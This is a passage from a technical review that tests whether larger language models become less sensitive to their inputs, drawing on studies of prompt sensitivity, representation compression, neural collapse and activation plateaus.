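| Llama 3 8B | 0.498 | 0.314 |
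| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.625 | 0.642 |
| Gemma 3n E4B (about 4 billion) | 0.677 | 0.123 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.541 | 0.170 |

In the Llama models, agreement varied more with the wording at every step up in size, and Matta and colleagues note this loss of invariance in their discussion. As the Gemma models got larger, agreement varied less with the wording, but stated confidence became slightly less steady. Asking Llama 3 8B to reason step by step only lowered the variation from 0.498 to 0.488.

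The Llama trend may be partly an artefact. If a small model gives scattered answers to every phrasing, its agreement might range only from 0.1 to 0.3, a difference of 0.2. A larger model that answers consistently under one phrasing but not another could range from 0.3 to 0.9, a difference of 0.6. The larger model would then look more sensitive because its agreement has further to fall. The results cover only 35 facts and models from several releases, so they can't establish a trend in either direction.

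### Typing errors

Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, followed the effect of damaged text through the layers of a model. They used grade-school maths problems and damaged them in six ways, including typing errors in 5% of the characters, scanning errors and words replaced by others that sound the same. At each layer they averaged the activations over all tokens and compared the clean and damaged versions of the problem:

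divergence = 1 − cos(clean activation, damaged activation)

The divergence is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The ratio of the average divergence in the deepest third of the layers to that in the shallowest third shows whether the effect of the damage grows or fades through the network.

| Model | Late divergence ÷ early divergence |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.59 |
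| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.90 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4.10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.29 |

The ratio rose with size for all six kinds of damage in both families. If larger models drew different inputs toward the same few internal states, the difference between the clean and damaged versions should shrink with depth, but it grew. However, the ratio measures only where the divergence builds up, not how large it is. Divergences of 0.02 early and 0.08 late give a ratio of 4, and so do 0.001 and 0.004. A larger model might have a higher ratio only because its early layers react less to a misspelled word.

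The pattern also appears in only some models. In Microsoft's Phi-3.5 and in Gemma 2 9B, between a fifth and three fifths of the initial divergence had disappeared by the last layer. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, almost none of it had disappeared, except with the sound-alike words. The largest of these five models is only about 2.5 times the size of the smallest, so much of the difference must come from their design or training.

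More divergence inside a model doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers. Labiosa and colleagues tested three further kinds of typing error on two of the models. Divergence in the last layer was 0.066 to 0.105 in Llama 3 8B and only 0.016 to 0.023 in Phi-3.5. Yet Llama still correctly answered 87% to 90% of the questions it had got right on clean text, compared with 60% to 72% for Phi. The divergence ratios are therefore no substitute for measuring how often typing errors change a model's answers at each size.

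### Base models and chat models

Post-training also affects how strongly a model reacts to wording, and it can obscure an effect of size. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, both with 7 billion parameters. For each question they collected 12 answers, spread over several paraphrases, and converted the answers to vectors that represent their meaning. They then split the total variance of the vectors in two:

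total variance = variance within each wording + variance between wordings

The share that lies between wordings is their measure of prompt sensitivity. Even if wording had no effect, the averages for different wordings would differ a little by chance. With k answers per wording, chance alone would produce a share of about 1/k. They used two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions (NQ):

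| Wordings × answers to each | Share expected by chance | Base, TriviaQA | Chat, TriviaQA | Base, NQ | Chat, NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 6 | 16.7% | 34.0% | 38.0% | 25.5% | 32.1% |
| 3 × 4 | 25.0% | 38.0% | 40.7% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 4 × 3 | 33.3% | 44.2% | 46.3% | 40.3% | 43.9% |
| 6 × 2 | 50.0% | 52.8% | 53.5% | 53.4% | 54.6% |

The chat model had the larger share in every row. Cox and colleagues conclude that it is more sensitive to the prompt and suggest that post-training may make a model overfit to particular wordings.

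But the share of variance that lies between wordings can rise either because the variance between them grows or because the variance within them shrinks. Suppose the variance between wordings is 1 and the variance within them is 3, which makes the share 25%. If post-training makes a model's answers to each wording more uniform, so that the variance within wordings falls to 1, the share rises to 50%, even though the wording has the same effect as before. Cox and colleagues mention earlier findings that RLHF narrows the range of a model's answers, so this is a real possibility.

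Another of their results is harder to explain away. They used the variation among the 12 answers to predict whether an answer was right. When they asked the chat model each question in six wordings instead of one, AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.836 on TriviaQA and from 0.681 to 0.731 on NQ. The base model's AUROC barely changed, from 0.875 to 0.881 on TriviaQA and from 0.778 to 0.779 on NQ. They call this calibration, but AUROC measures discrimination. So under a single wording, the consistency of the chat model's answers was a worse guide to accuracy than the base model's, and varying the wording closed part of the gap.

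### Reversed labels

Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, tested a change that should affect a model's answers, unlike the changes in the experiments described so far. They gave models a prompt with labelled examples, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", followed by a new case to label, and then swapped the labels in the examples. They still scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the swapped examples perfectly would score 0%, and one that ignored the swap would score as well as before.

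The small models mostly ignored the swap and kept labelling good reviews "positive". The largest models often followed it, which brought their scores well below the 50% expected from guessing. Google's PaLM showed this pattern across versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't depend on models whose size is secret. Larger models were also better at learning labels with no relevant meaning, such as "foo" and "bar", which a model can get right only by using the examples.

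Reversing the labels in the input changes the right answer, and larger models responded to this change more, which is the opposite of what Premise A predicts. Instruction-tuned models relied more on the labels' usual meaning and were worse at following reversed labels, so here too a change in training could hide an effect of size.

This ability is a disadvantage when the labels in the prompt are mistakes. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, analysed two kinds of very simple transformer for which they could derive the best possible solution. In both, a small model focuses on the most important features of the examples, while a larger one uses more of them. The extra features contain both information and noise, so noise affects the larger model more. Whether the extra responsiveness helps depends on whether the user intended the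 odd labels, which a model often has no way to detect.

### When the text contradicts what the model has memorized

The best evidence for harmful insensitivity in larger models comes from tests where the prompt contradicts what the model memorized in training. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) replaced the answer in a passage with another name or date of the same kind, then asked the original question. Within Google's T5 family, larger models more often gave the old answer from training instead of the new one in the passage.

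*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) collected tasks on which larger models do worse. Several of them test whether a model follows instructions that conflict with familiar text. In one, the model has to end a well-known saying with an unusual word, and larger models were more likely to write the usual ending. In another, the model has to repeat a sentence that contains a mistake, and larger models were more likely to correct it.

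These results and the reversed-label experiments may be compatible. A larger model has memorized more, but it also makes better use of its prompt, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger in each case. Wei and colleagues' prompts contained many consistent examples. In the saying with a changed ending, a single instruction conflicts with a phrase that appeared many times in training. If this explanation is right, larger models may respond less to a meaningful change when the prompt differs from a familiar text in one detail, but not in general.

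Yan and colleagues' altered maths problems fit that description, since each was a familiar problem with a changed condition. Their results suggest that strong models still had this weakness in early 2025, but don't isolate the effect of model size. The experiments on reversed labels and memorized facts used even older models, and a trend in PaLM from 8 to 540 billion parameters may not hold for systems with much longer post-training.

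## Whether larger models compress their representations more

One proposed reason that scale would make networks insensitive to their inputs is that larger networks compress those inputs, losing differences between them on the way to the output. Compression can mean that the activations spread over fewer dimensions, or that the activations of inputs with the same output move closer together. Either can happen without the other. For example, a classifier that maps every picture to one of ten points, one for each class, has perfectly tight clusters, but the ten points can span nine dimensions. Conversely, if all of a classifier's activations lie on one line, they use a single dimension, but the classes may still overlap.

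### Effective rank and intrinsic dimension

A layer of width 1,000 produces lists of 1,000 numbers, but these may vary mostly along a few directions. Effective rank measures how many. Researchers stack the activations for many inputs into a matrix, then use a singular value decomposition to find perpendicular directions and how far the data extend along each. If pᵢ is the share that belongs to direction i, then

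effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

*Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows that the effective rank rises as the directions' shares of the variance become more even, and equals k when k directions have equal shares. For example, if a layer's four dimensions account for 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 of the variance, the entropy of these shares is 0.94, so the effective rank is e^0.94, or about 2.6 out of 4.

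Published effective ranks depend on how researchers calculate the shares. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) calculates them from the singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances. In the example, this makes the shares more even and raises the effective rank to 3.6. The paper also averages the singular values over examples and training runs before calculating the rank, whereas others might average the ranks. Effective ranks from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

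Effective rank counts straight directions, so it overstates the complexity of curved data. Points spread evenly around a circle have an effective rank of 2, although a single number, the angle, is enough to locate each of them. The number of coordinates needed to locate a point is the intrinsic dimension, which is 1 for the circle. Most estimates of it come from distances between neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows as rᵈ, so one can estimate d from the distances to a point's k-th and (k/2)-th nearest neighbours:

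d ≈ ln 2 / ln(rₖ / rₖ/₂)

If the 128th neighbour is twice as far away as the 64th, d is 1. If it is only 7% farther away, d is about 10.

Estimates of dimension can mislead when the samples being compared contain different numbers of distinct words. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) found that nouns seemed to occupy more dimensions than prepositions in Qwen3-8B, but the sample had more than 2,600 different nouns and about 43 prepositions. With 25 words of each kind and 400 examples of each word, the prepositions had the higher dimension.

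The reversal happens because a word's activations in different contexts form a cluster. The estimate measures how one word varies with its context when the k nearest neighbours all lie inside that cluster, and how different words are arranged when they lie outside it. With N examples and n different words, each word has N/n examples, so the switch begins at n = N/k. For 10,000 examples and k = 128, that is about 78 words. Osman and colleagues confirmed this prediction in eight models. Four of them, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, came from Pythia, a family of open base models built for research on training and size. Comparisons between model sizes therefore need to use the same texts, number of examples and k.

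In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) question the dimension estimates themselves. They prove that a function with a finite Lipschitz constant cannot increase the intrinsic dimension of its input, and argue that the layers of nearly all neural networks are such functions. Yet in almost every study, the estimated dimension rises through the early layers, so the estimates must reflect something other than the true dimension. Schulte and Rügamer also show that common estimators underestimate the true dimension by more as it grows. If larger models did use more dimensions, this error could hide part of the increase.

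### Dimensions in use at different sizes

Larger models are usually wider, so the number of dimensions their representations use is hard to interpret without knowing the width. Suppose a model of width 512 has an effective rank of 100, and one of width 4,096 has an effective rank of 400. The larger model uses four times as many dimensions, but about 10% of those available, compared with about 20% in the smaller one.

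For premise A, the number of dimensions in use matters more than the share. Adding 512 dimensions that are always zero to the smaller model would halve the share in use, but the model would still respond to every input the same way. A falling share shows that some of the extra width goes unused, but the model may still distinguish between all the same inputs.

In the Pythia family, whose members all had the same training data, the intrinsic dimension of the token embeddings grows with size. *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025) compared models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and calculated how much of the width was redundant:

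redundancy = (width − intrinsic dimension) / width

The redundancy of the token embeddings was between about 90% and 98%, and stayed near 98% in models with 410 million parameters or more. At a constant 98% redundancy, a model that is twice as wide uses twice as many dimensions. However, a token's embedding is the same in every text, so embeddings can't show whether later layers discard differences between contexts.

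Activations show less change with scale. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) estimated intrinsic dimensions of roughly 5 to 38 in models with widths from 768 to 4,096, regardless of their size or number of layers. The paper interprets this as a sign that all of these networks compress language into a space of similar dimension. If so, wider models use about the same number of dimensions, and therefore a smaller share of their width. Given the errors that Schulte and Rügamer describe, the true number might even rise with width. Among the Llama models, a lower dimension in the last layer was associated with better performance, so low dimension alone does not show that a model lacks information it needs.

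*When Less is More* (2026) measured effective rank in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 90 billion. The researchers trained each model as a compressor, which turns a passage into a much shorter list of vectors that a second model uses to reconstruct the passage. The effective rank of these vectors rose with the compressor's size, but by less than its width did. Activations in the same models without this training might behave differently.

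None of these comparisons found that larger models use fewer dimensions. At most, the number of dimensions stays level while the width grows.

### Small models whose outputs degenerate

The clearest loss of dimensions occurs in small models. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) studied the Pythia models at many points during training. Late in training, the last-layer activations for different texts abruptly began to point in similar directions in the models with 160 million parameters or fewer, but not in the larger ones.

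Performance fell at about the same time. Between its best checkpoint and the end of training, the 160-million-parameter model dropped from 79.6% to 73.4% on a set of science questions. The singular values of the small models' unembedding matrices also became more and more even, then one very large value suddenly came to dominate.

Godey and colleagues attribute this to the models' width. The unembedding matrix turns an activation of d numbers into logits for tens of thousands of tokens, so the logits can vary in at most d independent ways, a limit called the softmax bottleneck. To find out when this limit starts to matter, they replaced the unembedding in several trained models with a matrix of limited rank, keeping everything else frozen. Predictions became noticeably worse once the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. They also used counts of which token follows each sequence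 of four tokens to estimate how many dimensions the statistics of language require. An approximation with 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions halved the error, but the error became negligible only after 10,000 to 15,000.

The small models also had far more training for their size. Every Pythia model was trained on 300 billion tokens, about 1,900 per parameter for the 160-million-parameter model and 25 for the 12-billion-parameter one. The timing fits the explanation based on width, but larger models might also degenerate if they were trained on as many tokens per parameter.

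*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) trained 108 models with 4 to 75 million parameters, varying the batch size, weight decay and learning rate as well as the size. The effective rank of the unembedding matrix helped to predict a model's performance but did not determine it.

### Neural collapse

Tightening clusters are the other kind of compression, and neural collapse is its extreme form. Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in image classifiers in 2020. It has four properties:

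- All inputs of a class have nearly the same last-layer activation, which is the mean for that class.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, have equal lengths and are separated by equal angles, as large as possible.
- The output weights for each class point in the same direction as its class mean.
- The network chooses the class whose mean is nearest to the activation.

Researchers measure the tightness of the clusters by comparing the variation within classes with the distance between them. For two classes with means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂², the ratio is

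(σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

Compression can be measured by dividing the sum of two classes' variances by twice the squared distance between their means. If the means for "cat" and "dog" are 10 apart and each class has a variance of 4, the ratio is 8/200, or 0.04. In complete collapse, both variances are 0, so the ratio is 0.

Long training pushes a classifier toward compressed representations because larger margins keep lowering the loss. Weight decay penalizes enlarging the margins through larger weights alone, but the network can also enlarge them by turning the activations of all cat pictures toward the direction that best separates cats from other classes. The best arrangement then spreads the class means as far apart as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means is −1/(C − 1), so three classes lie 120 degrees apart. This arrangement requires a width of at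 least C − 1.

Clusters don't always tighten steadily during training. In *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation*, Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. The two clusters tightened quickly for 30 to 40 passes through the data, then slowly loosened, though not to where they had started. At the turning point, the network still misclassified about 800 of the 8,192 training images. When they removed these difficult images and trained again, the clusters only tightened, but the network made more mistakes on new images. Fitting the difficult images thus required looser clusters. The share of difficult images depended slightly on the network's depth and hardly at all on its width.

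### Linguistic Collapse

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the possible next tokens, but it meets none of the usual conditions for neural collapse. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) tested whether neural collapse occurs anyway in models trained on TinyStories, a collection of 2.1 million short children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The stories contain 29,233 different tokens, while the widest model had a width of 1,024, so the ideal arrangement of class means was impossible. The classes also vary greatly in size, averaging 16,000 examples each with a standard deviation of over 32,000. Most language models are trained on only a few passes through their text, and training stops long before they could reach zero error.

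Zero error is impossible in any case, because the same text can have several continuations. More than half of the training sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in only three quarters of those. The activation for these four words therefore belongs to the class "comma" and at least one other class, and it cannot equal both class means.

Wu and Papyan trained 230 models with 3.4 to 205 million parameters. They combined six widths from 64 to 1,024 with five depths from 1 to 12 layers, trained for 1, 3 or 10 passes through the data, and used two strengths of weight decay. To separate the effect of collapse from that of size, they also compared 21 models of the same design, two layers deep and 768 wide, that saw the training data in different random orders. The last two columns of the table show how closely each property was related to the loss on new stories among those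 21 models. R² is the share of the variation in loss that the property accounts for.

| Property | As models get larger | R² at fixed size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight clusters | Stronger, more with width than depth | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| Class means of equal length | Stronger | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Equal angles between class means | Weaker | 0.22 | 0.032 |
| Class means spread evenly over a sphere | Stronger | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
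| Class means aligned with output weights | No clear trend | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| Alignment equally good for all classes | Stronger with width, weaker with depth | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Nearest class mean gives the predicted token | Mostly stronger | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

Larger models moved toward some properties of neural collapse, and longer training and stronger weight decay generally moved them further. Wu and Papyan call the tightening of the clusters dramatic, and tighter clusters were closely associated with lower loss across all the models. These results are the best evidence that some kind of compression increases with size.

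However, the measure of tightness may exaggerate the trend. Wu and Papyan took the usual ratio, which already divides by the squared distance between the class means, and divided by that squared distance again to give more weight to classes that are hard to tell apart. In the example of cats and dogs, this changes 0.04 to 0.0004. If all activations then doubled in length, the usual ratio would still be 0.04, but the modified one would fall to 0.0001, even though the clusters would be no tighter relative to the distance between them. The class means did get longer as models became wider and trained for longer, which may account for some of the fall in the modified ratio. The test with the nearest class mean doesn't have this weakness, and it also showed more collapse in larger models.

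At fixed size, the link with generalization is also weakest for the tightness of the clusters, the measure that matters most here. With seven tests, a cautious threshold for significance is 0.05/7, or about 0.007. The even spread of the class means, their alignment with the output weights and the nearest-mean test all meet that threshold, but cluster tightness doesn't. The result covers one small design trained for a single pass, and even the largest of the 230 models is tiny by current standards.

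### What compression discards

Tighter clusters can let a network make finer distinctions. Suppose a layer has one dimension, its activations range from 0 to 100, and the network can distinguish two clusters whose centres are at least four standard deviations apart. With a standard deviation of 10, only three centres fit, at 0, 40 and 80. With a standard deviation of 1, 26 fit. In two dimensions, the same spacings give 9 and 676 centres.

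The largest model that Wu and Papyan trained for ten passes similarly compressed each first name's cluster while keeping the names distinct. Its variation measure was 0.000063 for "Elizabeth" and 0.000088 for "Mary", compared with an average of 0.000177 across all tokens. The names' class means also overlapped less than average with those of other tokens.

But tight clusters would be harmful if there were too few of them, or if inputs that need different answers shared one. In the car problem, a paraphrase can safely share a cluster with the original, but the version in which the cars drive away from each other can't. Measures of tightness and dimension don't show which inputs a network has grouped together.

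Where the clusters form in the network also matters. Osman and colleagues found that in early and middle layers, nearly all of an activation's nearest neighbours came from the same word in other contexts. In the final layers, that share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 when the sample contained many different nouns. This drop would make sense if the final layers group texts by their next token instead. The model may still use differences that disappear there, because the attention for later tokens reads from the activations of earlier layers.

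*When Less is More* tested what larger compressors lose. Some passages contained an altered fact, such as Einstein being born in France, and the researchers used questions to check whether the altered version survived compression. Other questions covered relations, such as who did what to whom. The results below are for vectors that each represented four tokens of text. BLEU measures how closely the wording of the reconstruction matches the original, up to a maximum of 1.

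| Compressor | BLEU | Correct on altered facts | Correct on relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.95 | 83% | 83% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.94 | 84% | 83% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.97 | 74% | 69% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.94 | 83% | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.92 | 73% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.97 | 71% | 64% |

The largest compressors reproduced the wording best but lost more of the details that mattered to the meaning. In one case, a "blue-banded bee" became a "honey bee". Similarly, larger T5 models more often gave a memorized answer instead of the one in the passage.

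Too few dimensions can't explain these losses, because the larger compressors showed harmful insensitivity while using more dimensions, as measured by effective rank. Removing the weakest directions from an 8-billion-parameter compressor even made it more faithful to the passage, although removing more of them made it less faithful. Ordinary language models may lose much less, because attention gives them access to every token and they don't have to compress a passage into a few vectors.

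## Stable regions in the activations of language models

Compression describes where a network's activations lie. According to the pessimistic view, later layers also pull slightly different activations toward the same few states, so a difference between two inputs fades before it reaches the output.

Some evidence for stable regions came from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) gave the model ten-token passages of web text, altered the last token's residual stream vector after the first layer, and measured how much the output probabilities changed. In one version of the experiment, they rotated the vector without changing its length. When they started from an activation produced by text, the output barely changed until they had rotated the vector about 40 degrees. The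 output began to change immediately when they started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

Real activations therefore seem to lie in stable regions, also called activation plateaus. Heimersheim and Mendel warn that there may be a trivial explanation, for instance that GPT-2 behaves oddly when given vectors unlike those in ordinary use.

### Blending two prompts

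Janiak and colleagues, a team that included Heimersheim, examined what happens on the way from one real activation to another. One of their pairs of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "was in". After the first, Qwen2-0.5B's most likely next word is "quiet", and after the second it is "a". The experiment has four steps:

1. Run both prompts and save the last token's residual stream vector after the first layer. Call these vectors A and B.
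2. Mix the two in some proportion α between 0 and 1, which gives the vector A + α(B − A).
3. Run the first prompt again, but put the mixture in place of A and let the remaining layers finish.
4. Measure how far the final vector, just before the unembedding, has moved from where it was in the undisturbed run.

If F stands for all the layers after the first, with the earlier tokens of the first prompt left as they were, the distance is

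d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

The plots show the relative distance r(α) = d(α)/d(1), which is 0 at the start of the path and 1 at the end. A straight line would mean that the network responded evenly along the path. For three pairs of dissimilar prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, the curve was nearly flat, then jumped, then was nearly flat again. The gap between the logits of the two predicted words followed a similar curve, so the jump reflects a change in what the model predicts. For three pairs of similar prompts, such as prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts lie in different stable regions, while similar prompts probably share one.

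To study the effect of model size, they repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, using 50 evenly spaced values of α. They tested the OLMo and Qwen2 models listed earlier, which have 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In both families, larger models had a steeper median curve, and the median of the pairs' maximum slopes was also higher.

Training had a similar effect. Untrained OLMo models produced nearly straight lines, and the curves steepened as training went on. The steepening levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma, and they don't explain the exception. A workshop version of the work, *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper with more compute* (2024), calls the experiments preliminary.

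The regions may have less to do with meaning than the first examples suggest. Pairs of book passages in Qwen2-0.5B whose steepest slope was below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, while pairs with a slope above 10 ended in different tokens. Janiak and colleagues take this to support their conclusion about similar prompts. But one low-slope pair is "And when the" and "a year since, how much I am in the", which have little in common except their last word. Osman and colleagues found that an activation's nearest neighbours in early layers nearly all come from the same word in other contexts, so two passages that end in "the" probably have similar vectors after a single layer, whatever they are about.

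Another problem is that the curves showing the effect of size come from unrelated passages, so they measure how the output changes between a real text and an artificial one. Replacing A with B leaves the earlier tokens of the first passage in place, and the path therefore ends at a hybrid of the two passages. If the two prompts differed only in their last word, the replacement would give exactly the output for the second prompt.

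### What a steeper border means

It is tempting to read the steeper curves as evidence that larger models respond less to their inputs. But the relative distance runs from 0 to 1 in every model, so its average slope is always the same:

∫₀¹ r′(α) dα = r(1) − r(0) = 1

If a larger model's curve is steeper at the border, it must be flatter elsewhere. The experiment shows where along the path the response occurs, but not how large it is.

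Suppose that in two models, the border takes up a tenth of the path and the rest is flat. The smaller model's output moves 50 units in total, and the larger model's moves 100.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Relative slope in the flat parts | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Relative slope at the border | 6.4 | 8.2 |
| Average relative slope | 1 | 1 |
| Total distance d(1) | 50 | 100 |
| Actual slope in the flat parts | 20 | 20 |
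| Actual slope at the border | 320 | 820 |

When distances are divided by d(1), the larger model has flatter plateaus and a steeper border, as in the experiment. In undivided distance, it responds as much as the smaller model inside the regions and more at the border. The division removes the difference in total response, which is the subject of premise A. Undivided distances would not settle the matter either, because wide and narrow models have vectors of different lengths. Comparing how far the output probabilities move would be more useful.

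Only the ends of the path are activations that a text produces in the layer where the blending takes place. The vector halfway between "very" and "in" probably belongs to no text. A flat stretch around a real activation means that the model tolerates disturbances to that activation, which is a form of invariance, but it doesn't mean that the model treats two different texts alike. The evidence would support premise A only if larger models placed more pairs of texts that need different answers in the same region.

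The little evidence on whether larger models are less sensitive to their inputs suggests the opposite. In the larger Qwen2 models, Janiak and colleagues saw a smaller difference between the curves for similar and dissimilar prompts. They suspect that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. If so, a large model may have a border between "mist" and "dust" that a small one lacks. Their observation comes from a handful of examples, though, and they did not test it on the 1,000 pairs.

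The pessimistic view also includes the claim that the stable states are few, but the team did not count them. The feed-forward part of each layer contains thousands of gates, which behave roughly like switches. Each combination of switch settings corresponds to a small piece of activation space, called a polytope, on which the network is close to linear. Along a typical path in Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign, while the output seemed to cross only one border. A stable region must therefore cover many polytopes, but there are so many polytopes that there could still be a great many stable regions.

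Janiak and colleagues also mapped flat slices of activation space. They chose three real activations, computed the output at points across the plane through them, and coloured each point by how closely its output resembled the output of each original activation. In untrained OLMo-7B, the colours blended smoothly. By the end of training, after 2.75 trillion tokens, the map consisted of solid patches with sharp edges. In some of the maps, regions appear to split during training, which would increase the number of stable states.

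Splitting could also explain part of the steepening. Janiak and colleagues give two possible causes, that models develop more regions and that existing borders become sharper. It is hard to distinguish these using a median. Suppose the steepest slope is 10 for every pair of prompts with a border between them and 1 for every other pair. If 40% of pairs have a border, the median is 1. If new regions raise that share to 60%, the median rises to 10, even though no existing border has changed. If new regions are the cause, a steeper median would be a sign that the model distinguishes more inputs.

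### Depth and width

Larger models usually have more layers, and this alone could make their borders steeper. Experiments on GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, recorded the activations after each layer that followed the blending. The flat parts of the curve became flatter and the border sharper with every layer. The curve sharpened less by the end of the network when the blending took place later. When the number of layers between blending and recording was fixed, the curve sharpened wherever the blending took place, but early layers contributed more than late ones.

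Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, disturb the activations in an early layer and measure the response in the second-to-last layer, because plateaus are more pronounced when more layers lie in between.

The GPT-2 Large experiments also traced the sharpening to the feed-forward blocks. Holding the outputs of these blocks constant along the path removed the plateaus completely, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference to the curve. The feed-forward blocks were also most sensitive at the border, where the norm of their Jacobian rose sharply. A version of the model without layer normalization, which rescales the vector before each part of a layer, had almost the same plateaus as the original.

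A simple calculation shows how much depth could matter. Suppose that every layer of every model multiplies the slope at the border by 1.1, and that size has no other effect. The slope then depends only on how many layers follow the one where the blending takes place:

| Model | Layers after the blending | Slope at the border |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 15 | 4.2 |
| OLMo-7B | 31 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 23 | 9.0 |
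| Qwen2-1.5B | 27 | 13.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 27 | 13.1 |

Under this assumption, the border in OLMo-7B would be more than four times as steep as in OLMo-1B just because the model has twice as many layers. Comparing these two models therefore can't show that wider networks have sharper borders. Janiak and colleagues also found signs that depth matters within a single model. When they blended the activations of Qwen2-1.5B after the seventh layer, with 21 layers remaining, instead of after the first, the curve still jumped but was smoother.

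Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B both have 28 layers, so depth cannot explain any difference between them. Janiak and colleagues describe the curves as getting sharper with size in this family as well, which suggests that width also contributes. But this is only one pair of models, and they differ in other ways besides width.

The assumption that each layer contributes equally in small and large models may also be wrong. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) compared the residual stream before and after each layer in Pythia models of different sizes. The two vectors pointed in more similar directions in larger models, so each layer changed the stream less. If each layer of OLMo-7B multiplied the slope by 1.05 instead of 1.1, its 31 layers would produce a slope of 4.5, only slightly more than the 4.2 in OLMo-1B. Depth may therefore explain most of the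 steepening or little of it. Researchers could test this by measuring the curve after the same number of layers in every model, or by training models that differ only in depth.

### Error correction along meaningful directions

One theory is that plateaus in trained networks result from error correction, which networks need because they represent more features than they have dimensions. A feature here is a property of the text, such as its language or the gender of the person it describes, that the network represents as a direction in activation space. A space with 1,000 dimensions has at most 1,000 perpendicular directions, so a network that represents 20,000 features must use directions that overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. Because of this overlap, whenever one feature is active, it also produces weak signals for many others. To compute reliably, the network has to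 suppress these signals and pass on the features that are present.

The theory predicts that a disturbance along one feature should break out of the plateau at a smaller size than one spread over several features, because the first looks like a real signal and the second looks more like noise. Heimersheim and Mendel had found something similar in GPT-2 small, where moving an activation toward another real activation changed the output sooner than moving it in a random direction. Heimersheim later became less confident in this result, because further work suggested that the choice of random directions could account for much of the difference.

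Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the prediction with more careful controls, mostly in Gemma 2 9B. They turned an activation a toward a direction d without changing its length:

a(α) = cos(α) · a + sin(α) · ‖a‖ · d

Here α is the angle of the turn, and d is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to a. They gradually increased the angle until the response in a late layer reached a threshold, which they set at half of the smaller of the two maximum responses along the individual directions. They did this for two directions separately and for mixtures of the two, taking the median over 30 short passages of web text. If x and y are the amounts of the two directions in a mixture that just reaches the threshold, each divided by the amount that would be enough on its own, then

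xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

The exponent p measures whether the network treats the two directions as special. At p = 2, only the overall size of the disturbance matters (after adjusting for how sensitive the network is to each direction), and a mixture breaks out as easily as either direction alone. Above 2, a mixture has to be larger. For an equal mixture, the required size relative to a single direction is

2^(1/2 − 1/p)

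The required size is 1 at p = 2, about 1.05 at p = 2.3 and about 1.12 at p = 3. If the network had a completely separate threshold for each direction, p would be infinite and the required size would be 1.41.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's main candidates for features were average differences between the activations for matched texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They built 33 of these contrastive directions, covering 14 concepts, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. They took other candidates from a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to break activations down into features) and from MELBO, a method that searches for directions with a large effect on later layers. For comparison, they used random directions, differences between randomly paired activations, and principal components (the directions along which activations vary most).

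| Directions | Mean exponent p | 95% interval | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
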